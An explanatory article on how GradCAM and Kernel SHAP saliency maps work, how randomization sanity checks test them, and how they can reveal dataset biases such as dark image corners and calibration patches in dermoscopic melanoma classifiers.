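# Sanity checks for GradCAM and Kernel SHAP saliency maps, and their use in finding dataset bias in melanoma classifiers

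## Melanoma classifiers and the biases in their training images

A melanoma classifier is a program that takes a magnified photograph of a spot on the skin and returns a score for how likely the spot is to be melanoma, the skin cancer most likely to cause death. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn whatever features of their training photographs go along with the diagnosis, including some that have nothing to do with cancer. One way to look for such features is a saliency map, which colors the parts of a photograph that contributed most to the score. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) tested two methods of drawing these maps on melanoma classifiers, then used the maps to argue that some of the classifiers relied on the dark corners of the photographs.

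### Dermoscopy and the two errors

The photographs come from a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that reduces reflection from the skin's surface. It reveals colors and structures in the epidermis and upper dermis that the naked eye misses (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*). Some dermatoscopes touch the skin through a film of liquid, while others use polarized light and need no contact, and the two types show different structures. A dermoscopic image covers only about 12 millimeters of skin (Parvathaneni, Taylor and colleagues, 2025, *International Survey on Dermoscopic Image Management*).

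Melanoma is hard to tell from a nevus, a benign mole. Both grow from the same pigment cells. Nevi tend to be symmetric in color and structure and melanomas tend to be chaotic, but early melanomas often don't fit this pattern. Pham and colleagues cite a study of 206 melanomas in which 59 percent of those found during regular monitoring had none of the usual signs, and doctors caught them only by comparing old and new photographs. A classifier that receives a single photograph cannot make this comparison. Doctors can miss an early melanoma or remove too many harmless moles, and avoiding one error makes the other more likely.

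Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of nevi that it does not flag. Suppose a classifier scores three melanomas at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and four nevi at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags two of the three melanomas (sensitivity 67 percent) and does not flag three of the four nevi (specificity 75 percent). Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises sensitivity to 100 percent but reduces specificity to 50 percent. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not depend on the choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random melanoma scores higher than a random nevus. In this example, the melanoma scores higher in nine of the twelve melanoma–nevus pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

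A 2025 meta-analysis cited by Pham and colleagues put experienced dermatologists at 85.7 percent sensitivity and 81.3 percent specificity. Primary care physicians had 49.5 percent sensitivity and 91.3 percent specificity, so they missed about half the melanomas. Classifiers in clinical studies often have high sensitivity and low specificity. In PROVE-AI, a prospective study of 603 lesions, researchers set the threshold for 95 percent sensitivity, and the algorithm reached 96.8 percent with 37.4 percent specificity. DERM+, a device from the London company Skin Analytics, had 93.7 percent sensitivity and 24.4 percent specificity for melanoma, according to HealthDay's *AAD* (2026). Its specificity may be low partly because doctors had already selected every lesion in the study for biopsy, so the benign ones were presumably hard to tell from melanoma.

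*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's DERM system went live across 18 hospital trusts in the South East of England in October 2026, where it can discharge patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) describes a study of 8,391 patients in an autonomous pathway at two hospital sites, with few false negatives and no adverse outcomes within the available follow-up. Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues (2026) examined 37 systematic reviews in *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* and concluded that the evidence does not support unsupervised use. Their search ended in November 2024, before these results were available, but much of their criticism concerns the training and test images.

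### Retraining a network on skin

Dermoscopic image collections are small by machine learning standards, so developers usually start with a convolutional neural network already trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of everyday photographs. The network passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which slides small filters across the previous layer's output and records where each filter responds. Early filters tend to respond to edges and blobs of color, and later ones to textures and parts of objects. The last few layers turn these responses into a score for each class.

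To reuse the network for skin, developers replace the last layers and train on dermoscopic images with known diagnoses. Young and colleagues did this with Inception. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, used the older VGG16, froze all the filters and trained only the final classification layers. Both approaches adjust the trainable weights to lower the error on the training labels. If pigment and ink both predict the label, nothing in this procedure makes the network use pigment rather than ink.

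### HAM10000 and the ISIC archive

Young and colleagues trained on HAM10000, probably the best-known public dataset. *The HAM10000 dataset* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes its 10,015 images, which were collected over 20 years at two places. One is the dermatology department of the Medical University of Vienna, which sees high-risk patients with many moles. The other is Rosendahl's skin cancer practice in Queensland, where patients typically have severe sun damage. The equipment also varied. Vienna's oldest images are scans of photographic slides, and its largest series comes from MoleMax HD, a system for photographing the same moles over repeated visits.

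| Series in HAM10000 | Nevi | Melanomas | Images of all diagnoses with a pathology report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queensland | 803 | 342 | 100% |
| Vienna, scanned slides | 350 | 67 | 100% |
| Vienna, digital camera database | 1,832 | 680 | 77.1% |
| Vienna, MoleMax HD | 3,720 | 24 | 1.2% |
| Whole set | 6,705 | 1,113 | 53.3% |

The last column reflects the different ways the images were labeled. For just over half of them, a pathologist examined the lesion under a microscope after a doctor had cut it out. Tschandl and colleagues also accepted a nevus as benign if it had not changed over three follow-up visits or a year and a half. For typical benign lesions, two of them had to agree independently on the diagnosis, and for some facial keratoses they relied on confocal microscopy, which images living skin at nearly cellular resolution. These last three methods were used only for benign labels,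 so every melanoma in the set was surgically removed, while thousands of the nevi were not. If doctors do anything differently when they plan to remove a lesion, signs of it can therefore appear more often in the photographs of melanomas than in those of nevi.

HAM10000 is available through the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which pools datasets from clinics around the world. In *From Principles to Practice*, a set of slides from 2025, Kurtansky, one of the archive's administrators, counted 549,575 public images in 53 datasets, and 1,203,229 images including those still under embargo. Many papers train on the datasets from ISIC's public competitions. The 2019 set contains 12,875 nevi and 4,522 melanomas, according to the table in *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection*. The 2020 set has 33,126 images and, like HAM10000,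 relies on different evidence for its cancer and benign labels. According to *Skin tumor identification by means of convolutional neural network*, the cancer labels are based on pathology, and the benign labels on histology, long-term follow-up or expert opinion.

### How artifacts get into the pictures

A dataset bias is a pattern in the training images that will not hold for the patients on whom doctors use the model. It is often a spurious correlation, a link between an image feature and the label that has no medical basis. In the MoleMax row of the table, for example, only 24 of the 3,744 nevi and melanomas are melanomas (0.6 percent), compared with 27 percent in the other three series together. This difference has no biological cause; Tschandl and colleagues took their stable, long-monitored nevi from the MoleMax system and most of their melanomas from elsewhere. A network that could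 recognize the camera would have a strong clue to the diagnosis, and *Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2022) notes from earlier work that networks can easily tell camera models apart.

Other spurious correlations involve artifacts, which are visible things in the photograph that are not part of the disease, such as the dark corners that Young and colleagues noticed. A dermatoscope has a round field of view but the camera records a rectangle, so the picture is black wherever the rectangle extends past the circle. The amount of black depends on the instrument, the zoom and later cropping. In *MST-AI*, Khalkhali, Lee and colleagues (2025) had to write an algorithm to remove these frames, which are usually black and occasionally white, before they could measure skin color in ISIC images. Tschandl and colleagues cropped their scanned slides and MoleMax images by hand, which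 would have removed some of the black but evidently not all of it across the set. The corners are harmless if they are equally common in both classes, but there is little reason to expect that when several clinics and cameras each contribute a different mix of diagnoses.

Ink and rulers come from the doctor. Some dermatologists draw on the skin to mark where a lesion is, and some lay a ruler beside it to show its size. It seems likely that they do so more often for lesions that worry them, which would tie both to melanoma. (Other researchers have measured what ink and rulers do to a classifier's output.)

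The clearest example of bias is the colored patches, which are elliptical calibration charts that lie on the skin at the edge of the picture. Nauta and colleagues downloaded 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from the ISIC archive and found patches in 8,973 of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. The rule "patch means benign" is therefore always correct within that collection, but it would misclassify any melanoma photographed with a patch.

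Tschandl and colleagues discarded images in which bubbles in the contact gel blocked the view, but they deliberately kept images with hair because doctors encounter it in practice too.

### Biases without a place in the image

Three further biases cannot be located in a specific part of an image. The simplest is class imbalance. In the set of 5,403 nevi and 614 melanomas that Young and colleagues took from HAM10000, a model that classified every image as a nevus would be right about 90 percent of the time (they give 88) but would miss every melanoma. To correct the imbalance, they made altered copies of melanoma images and trained on equal numbers of each class.

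Skin tone imbalance is harder to fix, or even to measure. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) estimates skin type from pixel color in 17,728 ISIC images and places 1,407 of them, 7.9 percent, in types V and VI, the two darkest on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. The true share may well be lower. Researchers tried the same kind of estimate for *CAMEO* (2026), a study of fairness in skin diagnosis, but dropped it after checking the images classed as "dark" and finding that many were dark because of shadows, hair, lesion pigment or imaging artifacts. In HAM10000, most cases fall into types I and II, according to *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026). Researchers rely on estimates because few datasets record skin tone. Sollis and colleagues found skin tone labels in 3 of 35 public datasets. *MILK10k* (2025), a newer ISIC dataset that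 covers 48 diagnoses, does record skin tone, and Kurtansky also lists hair, gel and pen markings among its annotations.

Labels can also introduce bias. Pathologists disagree about which borderline lesions are melanomas, so a network trained on one group's diagnoses also learns that group's diagnostic habits. Tschandl and colleagues left out cases with ambiguous reports, such as those that favored a nevus without ruling out early melanoma. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also makes the test easier than diagnosis in a clinic.

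### Known and unknown biases

All three are what Young and colleagues call known biases, meaning that people know the data have them, even if nobody can say whether a particular model has learned them. An unknown bias is one nobody has thought to look for, such as an artifact that occurs in both classes but more often in one. The colored patches must have been an unknown bias until somebody noticed them.

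A high AUC on held-out images from the same source does not reveal either sort of bias, because those images share the training set's regularities. For example, a classifier for HAM10000 could ignore the lesion and give every MoleMax image a low score and every other image a high one. By the counts in the table, it would flag 1,089 of the 1,113 melanomas and pass 3,720 of the 6,705 nevi, for a sensitivity of 98 percent, a specificity of 55 percent and, with ties counted as half, an AUC of 0.77. Young and colleagues quote 0.79 for dermatologists. The comparison is loose because the test images differ, but a developer who saw only the 0.77 would have no cause for alarm. We cannot tell from the counts whether any real network does this.

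Average test performance can hide known biases just as easily. If dark-skinned patients supply 8 percent of the test images, a classifier can do poorly on them and the average will barely change. HAM10000 includes several photographs of some lesions, so a careless split puts the same lesion in both training and test data. Sollis and colleagues found the ISIC archive in 21 of their 37 reviews, and worry that seemingly independent results share test images.

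Classifiers can be less accurate on images from new sources. Pham and colleagues report that the best algorithm of the 2019 ISIC competition fell from 82.0 percent balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) on a familiar benchmark to 58.8 percent on a set built to resemble clinical variety. Part of the fall came from diagnoses that were missing from the training data, so artifacts cannot explain all of it. Developers can see from such a drop that something is wrong, but they need other evidence to find the cause.

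People hoped saliency maps would help find unknown biases. A saliency map has the same shape as the photograph, and the color at each point shows how much that region counted towards the classifier's output. Laid over the photograph, it might highlight the mole or a ruler. It could therefore reveal a bias that nobody suspected, before the model is used on patients. Young and colleagues point out that the standard remedies, penalties on model complexity and larger datasets, cannot identify a specific bias at that stage. Saliency maps also have limits. They can highlight a corner or an ink line, but they can't locate class imbalance or labelling habits, which have no position in the image, or a camera's overall color cast, which affects the whole image. Pham and colleagues add that a map highlighting the lesion does not prove that the model had a clinically valid reason for its answer. A map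 is also useful only if it reflects what the network computed, and that depends on how the method produces it. Young and colleagues chose two methods that work very differently. GradCAM uses the network's internal filter responses, while Kernel SHAP hides parts of the image and measures how the score changes.

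## How GradCAM and Kernel SHAP produce a saliency map

### GradCAM

GradCAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) starts from a convolutional network's feature maps, the grids of numbers that record each filter's responses. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues took these maps from the last convolutional layer, because late filters respond to parts of objects and the grid still preserves where they responded. The classification layers after it lose that location information. The saliency maps located objects progressively worse when they used earlier layers.

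For a melanoma score, the method works as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the network. Keep the last layer's feature maps and the raw melanoma score, which is the number that the network later converts into a probability.
2. Calculate the gradient of the score with respect to every number in every feature map. This is the rate at which the score would rise if the filter's response at that position became slightly stronger.
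3. Average the gradients over all positions in a feature map to get that map's weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results, position by position.
5. Replace negative sums with zero, then enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph and color it.

In symbols, if y is the score, Aₖ is feature map k and Z is the number of positions in the grid:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

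map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose a network's last layer has two filters, each producing a 2-by-2 grid of values. One filter responds to the photograph's dark corner, with a value of 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. The other responds to the lesion, with a value of 3 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. If the filters' weights for melanoma are 0.5 and 0.2, the weighted sums are 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 at the corner and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 at the lesion. The corner is therefore the brightest part of the map, even though the lesion filter responded almost as strongly.

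Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the grid with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighboring cells according to distance. In this example, the exact center of the enlarged map gets the average of all four cells, 0.65. That is higher than the lesion's 0.6, although neither filter responded to anything there.

### How GradCAM loses negative evidence

If the dark corner counts against melanoma, with a weight of −0.5, the sum at the top left is −2.0. The last step changes this to zero, so the map highlights only the lesion. In the simplest kind of network, which averages each feature map and adds up the averages with fixed weights, the four sums before this step add up to the melanoma score (apart from a constant). Here they add up to −1.4. The corner has pulled the score well below zero, but a developer looking at the melanoma map would see only the highlighted lesion.

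Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values to show only what supports a class. They tested this choice on ImageNet by drawing a box around the highlighted area and comparing it with the labeled object. The error rate was 59.65 percent with negative values removed and 74.98 percent with them left in. But maps do better on this test when they outline the object, so the results don't show whether something outside the object changed the score, which is what matters when looking for dataset bias.

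Selvaraju and colleagues recover the missing evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients to show which regions count against a class. In the example, the corner's weight becomes 0.5 and the lesion's becomes −0.2, so the map shows the corner but not the lesion. If the classifier has separate melanoma and nevus scores, a developer could also draw the nevus map. Either way, the developer needs more than one map per photograph to see the evidence for and against melanoma.

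Averaging the gradients can cause a different error. Suppose the gradients for the corner filter are −0.4 at the top left and 0.8 at each of the other three positions. Their average is 0.5, so GradCAM highlights the top left, although a stronger response there would lower the score. This can't happen if the network's next step is to average each feature map, because every position then has the same gradient. Young and colleagues added a pooling layer after Inception, and if it averages over the whole grid, as such layers usually do, their maps avoid this problem. The error can still occur in networks such as VGG16, whose classification layers treat each position separately.

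A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes. If the score has leveled off, the gradient can be close to zero even though removing the feature would change the score a lot. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows this leveling off in an Inception network by gradually brightening photographs from black. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely moves. The article covers gradients for pixels, but a network's classification layers can level off too.

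### Why one blob can cover a whole lesion

The grid in VGG16 has 14 by 14 positions, so on a dermoscopic image about 12 millimeters across, each cell is almost a millimeter wide. Inception v3, a common version of the network that Young and colleagues used, ends in an 8-by-8 grid at its standard image size, which makes each cell 1.5 millimeters wide. Many of the lines and dots that dermatologists look for inside a lesion are much finer than this. Each position also depends on an area of the photograph much larger than its own cell, because every layer combines neighboring responses from the layer before. A bright cell at the edge of a lesion could therefore reflect something outside the lesion.

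A small lesion may occupy only a few grid cells, which interpolation blends into one smooth blob. Young and colleagues give the example of a nevus that all 30 of their models misclassified as melanoma. It contained more than one type of pigment network, a possible sign of melanoma, but the GradCAM blob covered almost the entire lesion, so the map couldn't show whether the models had relied on that sign. Young and colleagues called the explanation clinically meaningless.

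Thin objects can also disappear from the map. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that low resolution is why one of their maps missed some bicycles, and a map could presumably miss hairs or ruler marks for the same reason. They also offer a sharper version, Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the enlarged map by a separate pixel-level map, but Young and colleagues used plain GradCAM.

### Kernel SHAP and the Shapley value

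Kernel SHAP runs the network many times with different combinations of regions in the photograph hidden. Hiding only one region at a time would miss the effect of regions that duplicate each other. Suppose a network lowers the melanoma score by 0.20 whenever a photograph has at least one dark corner. If all four corners are dark, hiding any one of them doesn't change the score because three remain, so every corner appears irrelevant.

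In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee deal with this by using the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are the image regions and the earnings are the score. Starting with every region hidden, we reveal them one at a time and record how much each one changes the score. A region's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order. In the example with four corners, the first corner revealed causes the whole drop of 0.20. Each corner comes first in a quarter of the orders, so each gets −0.05.

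With M regions, let v(S) be the score when only the regions in the set S are visible. The Shapley value of region i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of regions that doesn't include region i, and |S| is the number of regions in the set. The second bracket is the change in score when region i joins the set. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the regions in which exactly the regions in S come before region i.

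This example uses invented melanoma scores for a photograph with two regions, a lesion and a dark corner. We hide regions by painting them the color of the surrounding skin. The score is 0.10 with both regions hidden, 0.60 with only the lesion visible, 0.05 with only the corner visible and 0.30 for the whole photograph. Revealing the lesion first raises the score by 0.50, from 0.10 to 0.60. Revealing it second raises the score by 0.25, from 0.05 to 0.30. The average is 0.375. Revealing the corner lowers the score by 0.05 if it comes first and by 0.30 if it comes second, for an average of −0.175. The two averages add up to 0.20, the difference between the score for the whole photograph and the score with both regions hidden.

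Lundberg and Lee call this last property local accuracy. They also require missingness, meaning that a feature already absent from the input gets a value of zero, and consistency, meaning that if a model changes so that a region adds at least as much as before in every combination, the region's value must not fall. They prove that among methods that assign each region a value and add the values up, only the Shapley value has all three properties. Young and colleagues give this uniqueness as a reason for choosing Kernel SHAP. But the proof assumes a fixed set of regions and a fixed way of hiding them, and different choices can lead to very different values.

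Young and colleagues' other reason is that Shapley values agreed better with human explanations than two rival methods did. This is weaker support, because Lundberg and Lee's experiments used tiny models with rules a person could follow, and involved no photographs. People divided up credit for a sickness score based on two symptoms, and for a profit that three men earned together.

### Regression and sampling

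Two regions require only four versions of the photograph. Twenty regions require 1,048,576, and fifty require more than a quadrillion. Kernel SHAP makes this manageable by turning the problem into a regression. It fits a formula in which the score equals a starting value plus the values of whichever regions are visible. The versions don't count equally in the fit. The weight of a version with the set S visible is:

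(M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|)]

C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. With ten regions, a version with one region visible or one region hidden has a weight of 0.1, while a version with five visible has a weight of about 0.0014. Versions that most clearly isolate a single region get large weights. The fully hidden and fully visible versions have infinite weight, so the formula must match their scores exactly. Lundberg and Lee prove that a regression with these weights on all the versions gives the Shapley values.

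We can check this with the lesion and the corner. Without the requirement to match the whole photograph, the best fit would be 0.50 for the lesion and −0.05 for the corner. These add up to 0.45, which is 0.25 more than the required 0.20. Both versions have the same weight, so the regression subtracts half of this excess, 0.125, from each value, giving 0.375 and −0.175 as before.

The fitted formula only summarizes the network's scores, and it predicts 0.475 for the lesion alone, where the network gave 0.60. Covering the corner would raise the network's score by 0.30, which is more than the corner's Shapley value of −0.175 suggests, because that value also includes the corner's much smaller effect when the lesion is hidden.

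The regression can use fewer versions by sampling them at random in proportion to their weights, but the results then vary from run to run. In *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), Covert and Lee examined the error on census records and other tabular data and found that almost all of it was random variation, with negligible bias. For a modified form of the method, they prove that the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. They criticize the original method for giving no guidance on how many to use.

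Covert and Lee also made sampling more efficient by scoring each random version of the photograph along with its complement, in which the visible and hidden regions are swapped. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that this pairing helps, and 256 samples were enough for very accurate estimates in its example. Young and colleagues don't report how many regions or samples they used.

### What to put in place of a hidden region

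A convolutional network takes a complete image as input, so hiding a region means filling it with other pixel values. In Lundberg and Lee's theory, the score for a partly hidden photograph is the average score over everything the hidden regions might have contained, given what remains visible. This average is too hard to calculate for most models, so Lundberg and Lee simplify it by assuming first that the regions are independent and then that the model is linear. Under both assumptions, a single average fill value is enough. Neither assumption is realistic for photographs of skin, because neighboring regions share skin color and lighting, dark corners tend to occur together, and a neural network is not linear.

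*Explaining by Removing* (2020) compares 26 explanation methods and finds that they differ in how they remove features, which model output they study and how they summarize each feature's influence. The Shapley formula specifies only the last of these. Repeating the example with black as the fill value shows how much the removal method matters. Painting a black corner black changes nothing, so the version with only the lesion visible is identical to the whole photograph. For simplicity, we assume that a black patch over the lesion has the same effect as a skin-colored one, so the model's output is 0.05 when the lesion is covered and the corner is dark.

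| | Skin-colored fill | Black fill |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both regions hidden | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Score with only the lesion visible | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Score with only the corner visible | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Score for the whole photograph | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value of the lesion | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of the corner | −0.175 | 0 |

Both columns use the same network, so its reliance on the corner is the same. But with black fill, the corner gets a value of zero and the lesion's value is also lower. Local accuracy holds in both columns, so checking that the values add up would not reveal the problem.

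Other reference colors create the same blind spot. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that integrated gradients, another method that compares a photograph with a reference picture, gives no importance to pixels that match the reference's color, even if they make up the main object. This happens because, as *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains, a placeholder can't be distinguished from a real input with the same value.

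The color a developer has used may not be obvious. Zero is a common fill value, but the standard preparation of images for Inception rescales pixels to between −1 and 1, which makes zero a mid-gray. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a similar example, in which two equivalent linear models of height, weight and gender get different Shapley values because they encode gender differently, which changes what zero means.

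A fill value can also add an apparent feature to the image. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) describes a classifier that labeled a photograph of a skunk as a mouse after a single pixel was changed to black, probably because the pixel resembled an eye. On skin, a black fill can resemble dense pigment, and blue-gray areas are among the signs that dermatologists look for in melanoma. CT scans are easier to fill than dermoscopy images, which have no obvious equivalent to the air in a CT scan. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) fills hidden regions with the value for air, which has a physical meaning and already surrounds the body in the scan.

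Even a harmless-looking fill color can change the network's output, because photographs with patches painted over them are unlike anything in its training data. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out parts of ImageNet photographs and found that a convolutional network increasingly labeled them as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. With a quarter of the image blacked out, the labels had little connection to the subject. They then made maps with LIME, which uses a regression similar to Kernel SHAP's but with different weights. They tried eight fill colors, and the top regions from any two colors overlapped hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. They did not run this comparison on Kernel SHAP, but it depends on the same kind of altered photographs.

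In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) found the same problem in a medical classifier. The classifier correctly identified a tumor in a brain scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumor visible. If a melanoma classifier did this, Kernel SHAP would present plain skin as evidence for melanoma, because covering the skin would lower the melanoma score.

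There are several partial remedies. Jain and colleagues retrained their network on photographs with half the patches removed, which made it much more stable. But the retrained network is a different model, so its maps don't necessarily explain the original. They also tested vision transformers, which process an image as separate pieces and can leave some out. This avoids the fill value but isn't possible with Inception. Sridhar and colleagues applied a linear correction to the output scores without changing the network, which improved the LIME and SHAP rankings on the brain scans.

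Another remedy is to fill hidden regions from other photographs. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) defines a version that averages over randomly chosen reference images. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) uses a simpler method, with the average of 50 random images as a single fill. Real photographs look more natural than flat color, but they can contain the same artifacts, and the more common an artifact is among them, the fainter it becomes on the map. If four in ten reference photographs also had a dark corner, the corner's value in the example would shrink from −0.175 to −0.105.

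The fill value can change which part of an image the map highlights. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), Shapley values fell mainly on the background with zero as the fill value, and mainly on the object with values learned for the purpose. The second result looks more sensible, but that doesn't make the learned values more faithful, since a classifier may really have used the background. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), a paper on physics models, recommends reporting the fill value with every map, because maps made with different values measure different things and need not be correlated. For dark corners, a skin-colored fill seems the most useful, since it shows what would happen if the corner were ordinary skin. Young and colleagues don't report their fill value, but they did find dark corners with their maps, which suggests that it was not plain black.

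### How the two methods compare

| | GradCAM | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Feature maps and gradients | Output scores only |
| Repeat runs | Identical | Slightly different, because of sampling |
| Resolution | Depends on the network's last grid | Depends on the chosen regions |
| Sign | Evidence for one class | Evidence for and against |
| Cost per photograph | One forward pass and part of a backward pass | One forward pass per sampled version |

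Kernel SHAP works on any model, but GradCAM needs a network with convolutional feature maps and access to its gradients, although Young and colleagues call both methods model-agnostic. A hospital that could submit altered photographs to a commercial device and read its scores could run Kernel SHAP without the manufacturer's help, but not GradCAM.

When Young and colleagues ran each method twice on the same photograph and model, the GradCAM maps were identical, while the Kernel SHAP maps had an average structural similarity of 0.92, where 1 means identical. In the Kernel SHAP maps, Young and colleagues colored regions that raised the melanoma score green and regions that lowered it red. A corner that counted against melanoma could therefore appear in red, whereas GradCAM's melanoma map would leave it blank.

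Developers can make Kernel SHAP's regions as small as they like, but dividing a photograph into more regions requires more samples. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain the classification of a handwritten digit. If each run of a melanoma classifier took a hundredth of a second, 50,000 runs would take about eight minutes per photograph. Kernel SHAP would then need more than two days for the 400 photographs in Young and colleagues' test set, while GradCAM could process them all in seconds.

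GradCAM and Kernel SHAP may highlight different regions. Selvaraju and colleagues compared GradCAM with a simpler relative of Kernel SHAP, which makes a map by covering one patch of the image at a time. Over 2,510 photographs, the average rank correlation between the two maps was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both put the regions in the same order. This correlation is weak, although they took it as evidence of GradCAM's faithfulness because older methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220.

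The two maps can also agree and both be wrong. If a dark corner lowers the melanoma score, GradCAM removes it from the melanoma map because its value is negative, and Kernel SHAP with black fill gives it a value of zero. Both maps would then highlight only the lesion, for unrelated reasons, and neither would show the corner's effect.

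## Randomization tests and what passing them shows

A saliency method can highlight a sensible part of a photograph that the classifier never used, so developers need to test the method before they trust its maps. Nobody knows a melanoma classifier's real reasons for its scores, so the maps can't be compared with them directly. A sanity check is a much weaker test. Researchers change the network drastically, for instance by erasing everything it has learned, and see whether the map changes too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two such checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), and Young and colleagues later ran similar ones on melanoma classifiers.

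Every saliency method has invariances, meaning changes to the network or its training data that leave the maps the same. Adebayo and colleagues argue that researchers can safely reject a method if it is insensitive to something that matters for their task. For dataset bias, the network's weights matter because they hold whatever the network has learned about dark corners or ink. For example, the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the gradient (w₁, w₂) with respect to its inputs, so changing the weights changes the gradient map. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, doesn't use the weights, so its output would stay the same.

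### Randomizing the weights

In the parameter randomization test, researchers first make a saliency map with the trained network. They then replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and make a new map of the same photograph. They work down the network, randomizing one more layer each time, until every layer is random. Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomization. They also randomized one layer at a time while leaving the others as trained, to see how much the maps depended on that layer.

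Their main network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. They randomized it in 17 steps. They also tested a small convolutional network and a network without convolutions. They trained these on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

Two methods clearly responded to the new weights: GradCAM and the plain gradient map, which shows how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Guided Backpropagation also calculates gradients for pixels, but discards negative values at each step back through the network. Guided GradCAM takes its pixel-level detail from Guided Backpropagation. On every network and dataset, the maps from both methods stayed the same however many layers were random. The single-layer tests gave similar results.

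Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps on an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Guided Backpropagation produced virtually identical maps for the trained network and for one with completely random weights, so a radiologist could not have learned from either map how the network estimated age.

Integrated gradients and a simpler method, gradient × input, gave mixed results. Both multiply gradients by pixel values. With a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues found out why by multiplying a fixed picture by random numbers instead of gradients. The picture's structure dominated the result. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that this multiplication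 makes maps similar whatever the weights are. They also found that conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

Adebayo and colleagues mention SHAP only in their review of related work and did not test Kernel SHAP. The nearest evidence concerns other methods that hide parts of the image. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that maps from one such method became less similar to the originals as more of the model's layers were randomized. But that method learns which parts to mask and Kernel SHAP doesn't, so the result doesn't establish that Kernel SHAP would behave the same way.

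### Shuffling the labels

In the label randomization test, researchers shuffle the labels of the training pictures, so that a picture of a seven might be labeled "three", and train a new network on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until it got more than 95 percent of the training labels right, which it could do only by memorizing them. It did no better than chance on new pictures. They compared its saliency maps of those new pictures with the maps from a network trained on the true labels.

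If a method produces the same maps for a model trained on the correct labels and one trained on random labels, it can't be explaining the relationship between pictures and labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of explanations for CT scans that stay the same when the model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

They ran this test only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The gradient maps changed substantially, and the GradCAM maps broke up into disconnected pieces. The Guided Backpropagation maps also changed, but they still gave positive importance to most of the digit, so an observer could have mistaken them for real explanations. The evidence that GradCAM depends on the labels therefore comes from small grayscale images that are much simpler than dermoscopic ones.

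The label test also requires two separately trained networks, which the weight test does not. These networks can differ even when trained on the same labels, because training usually starts from random weights. To attribute a change in the maps to the labels, researchers would also need to know how much the maps differ between two networks trained on the true labels.

### Edge detectors and lesion borders

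Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector and found that some looked very similar. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar, and these were also the maps that barely changed under randomization.

Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a very small network, which applies one 3-by-3 filter across the picture, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the nearby positions where the filter responded. In a uniform area, the filter responds at all nine positions or at none, so every pixel there has the same gradient. At an edge, it responds at only some positions, so the gradient changes. Edges therefore appear in the map even if the filter's weights are random. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks,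 but they don't prove it.

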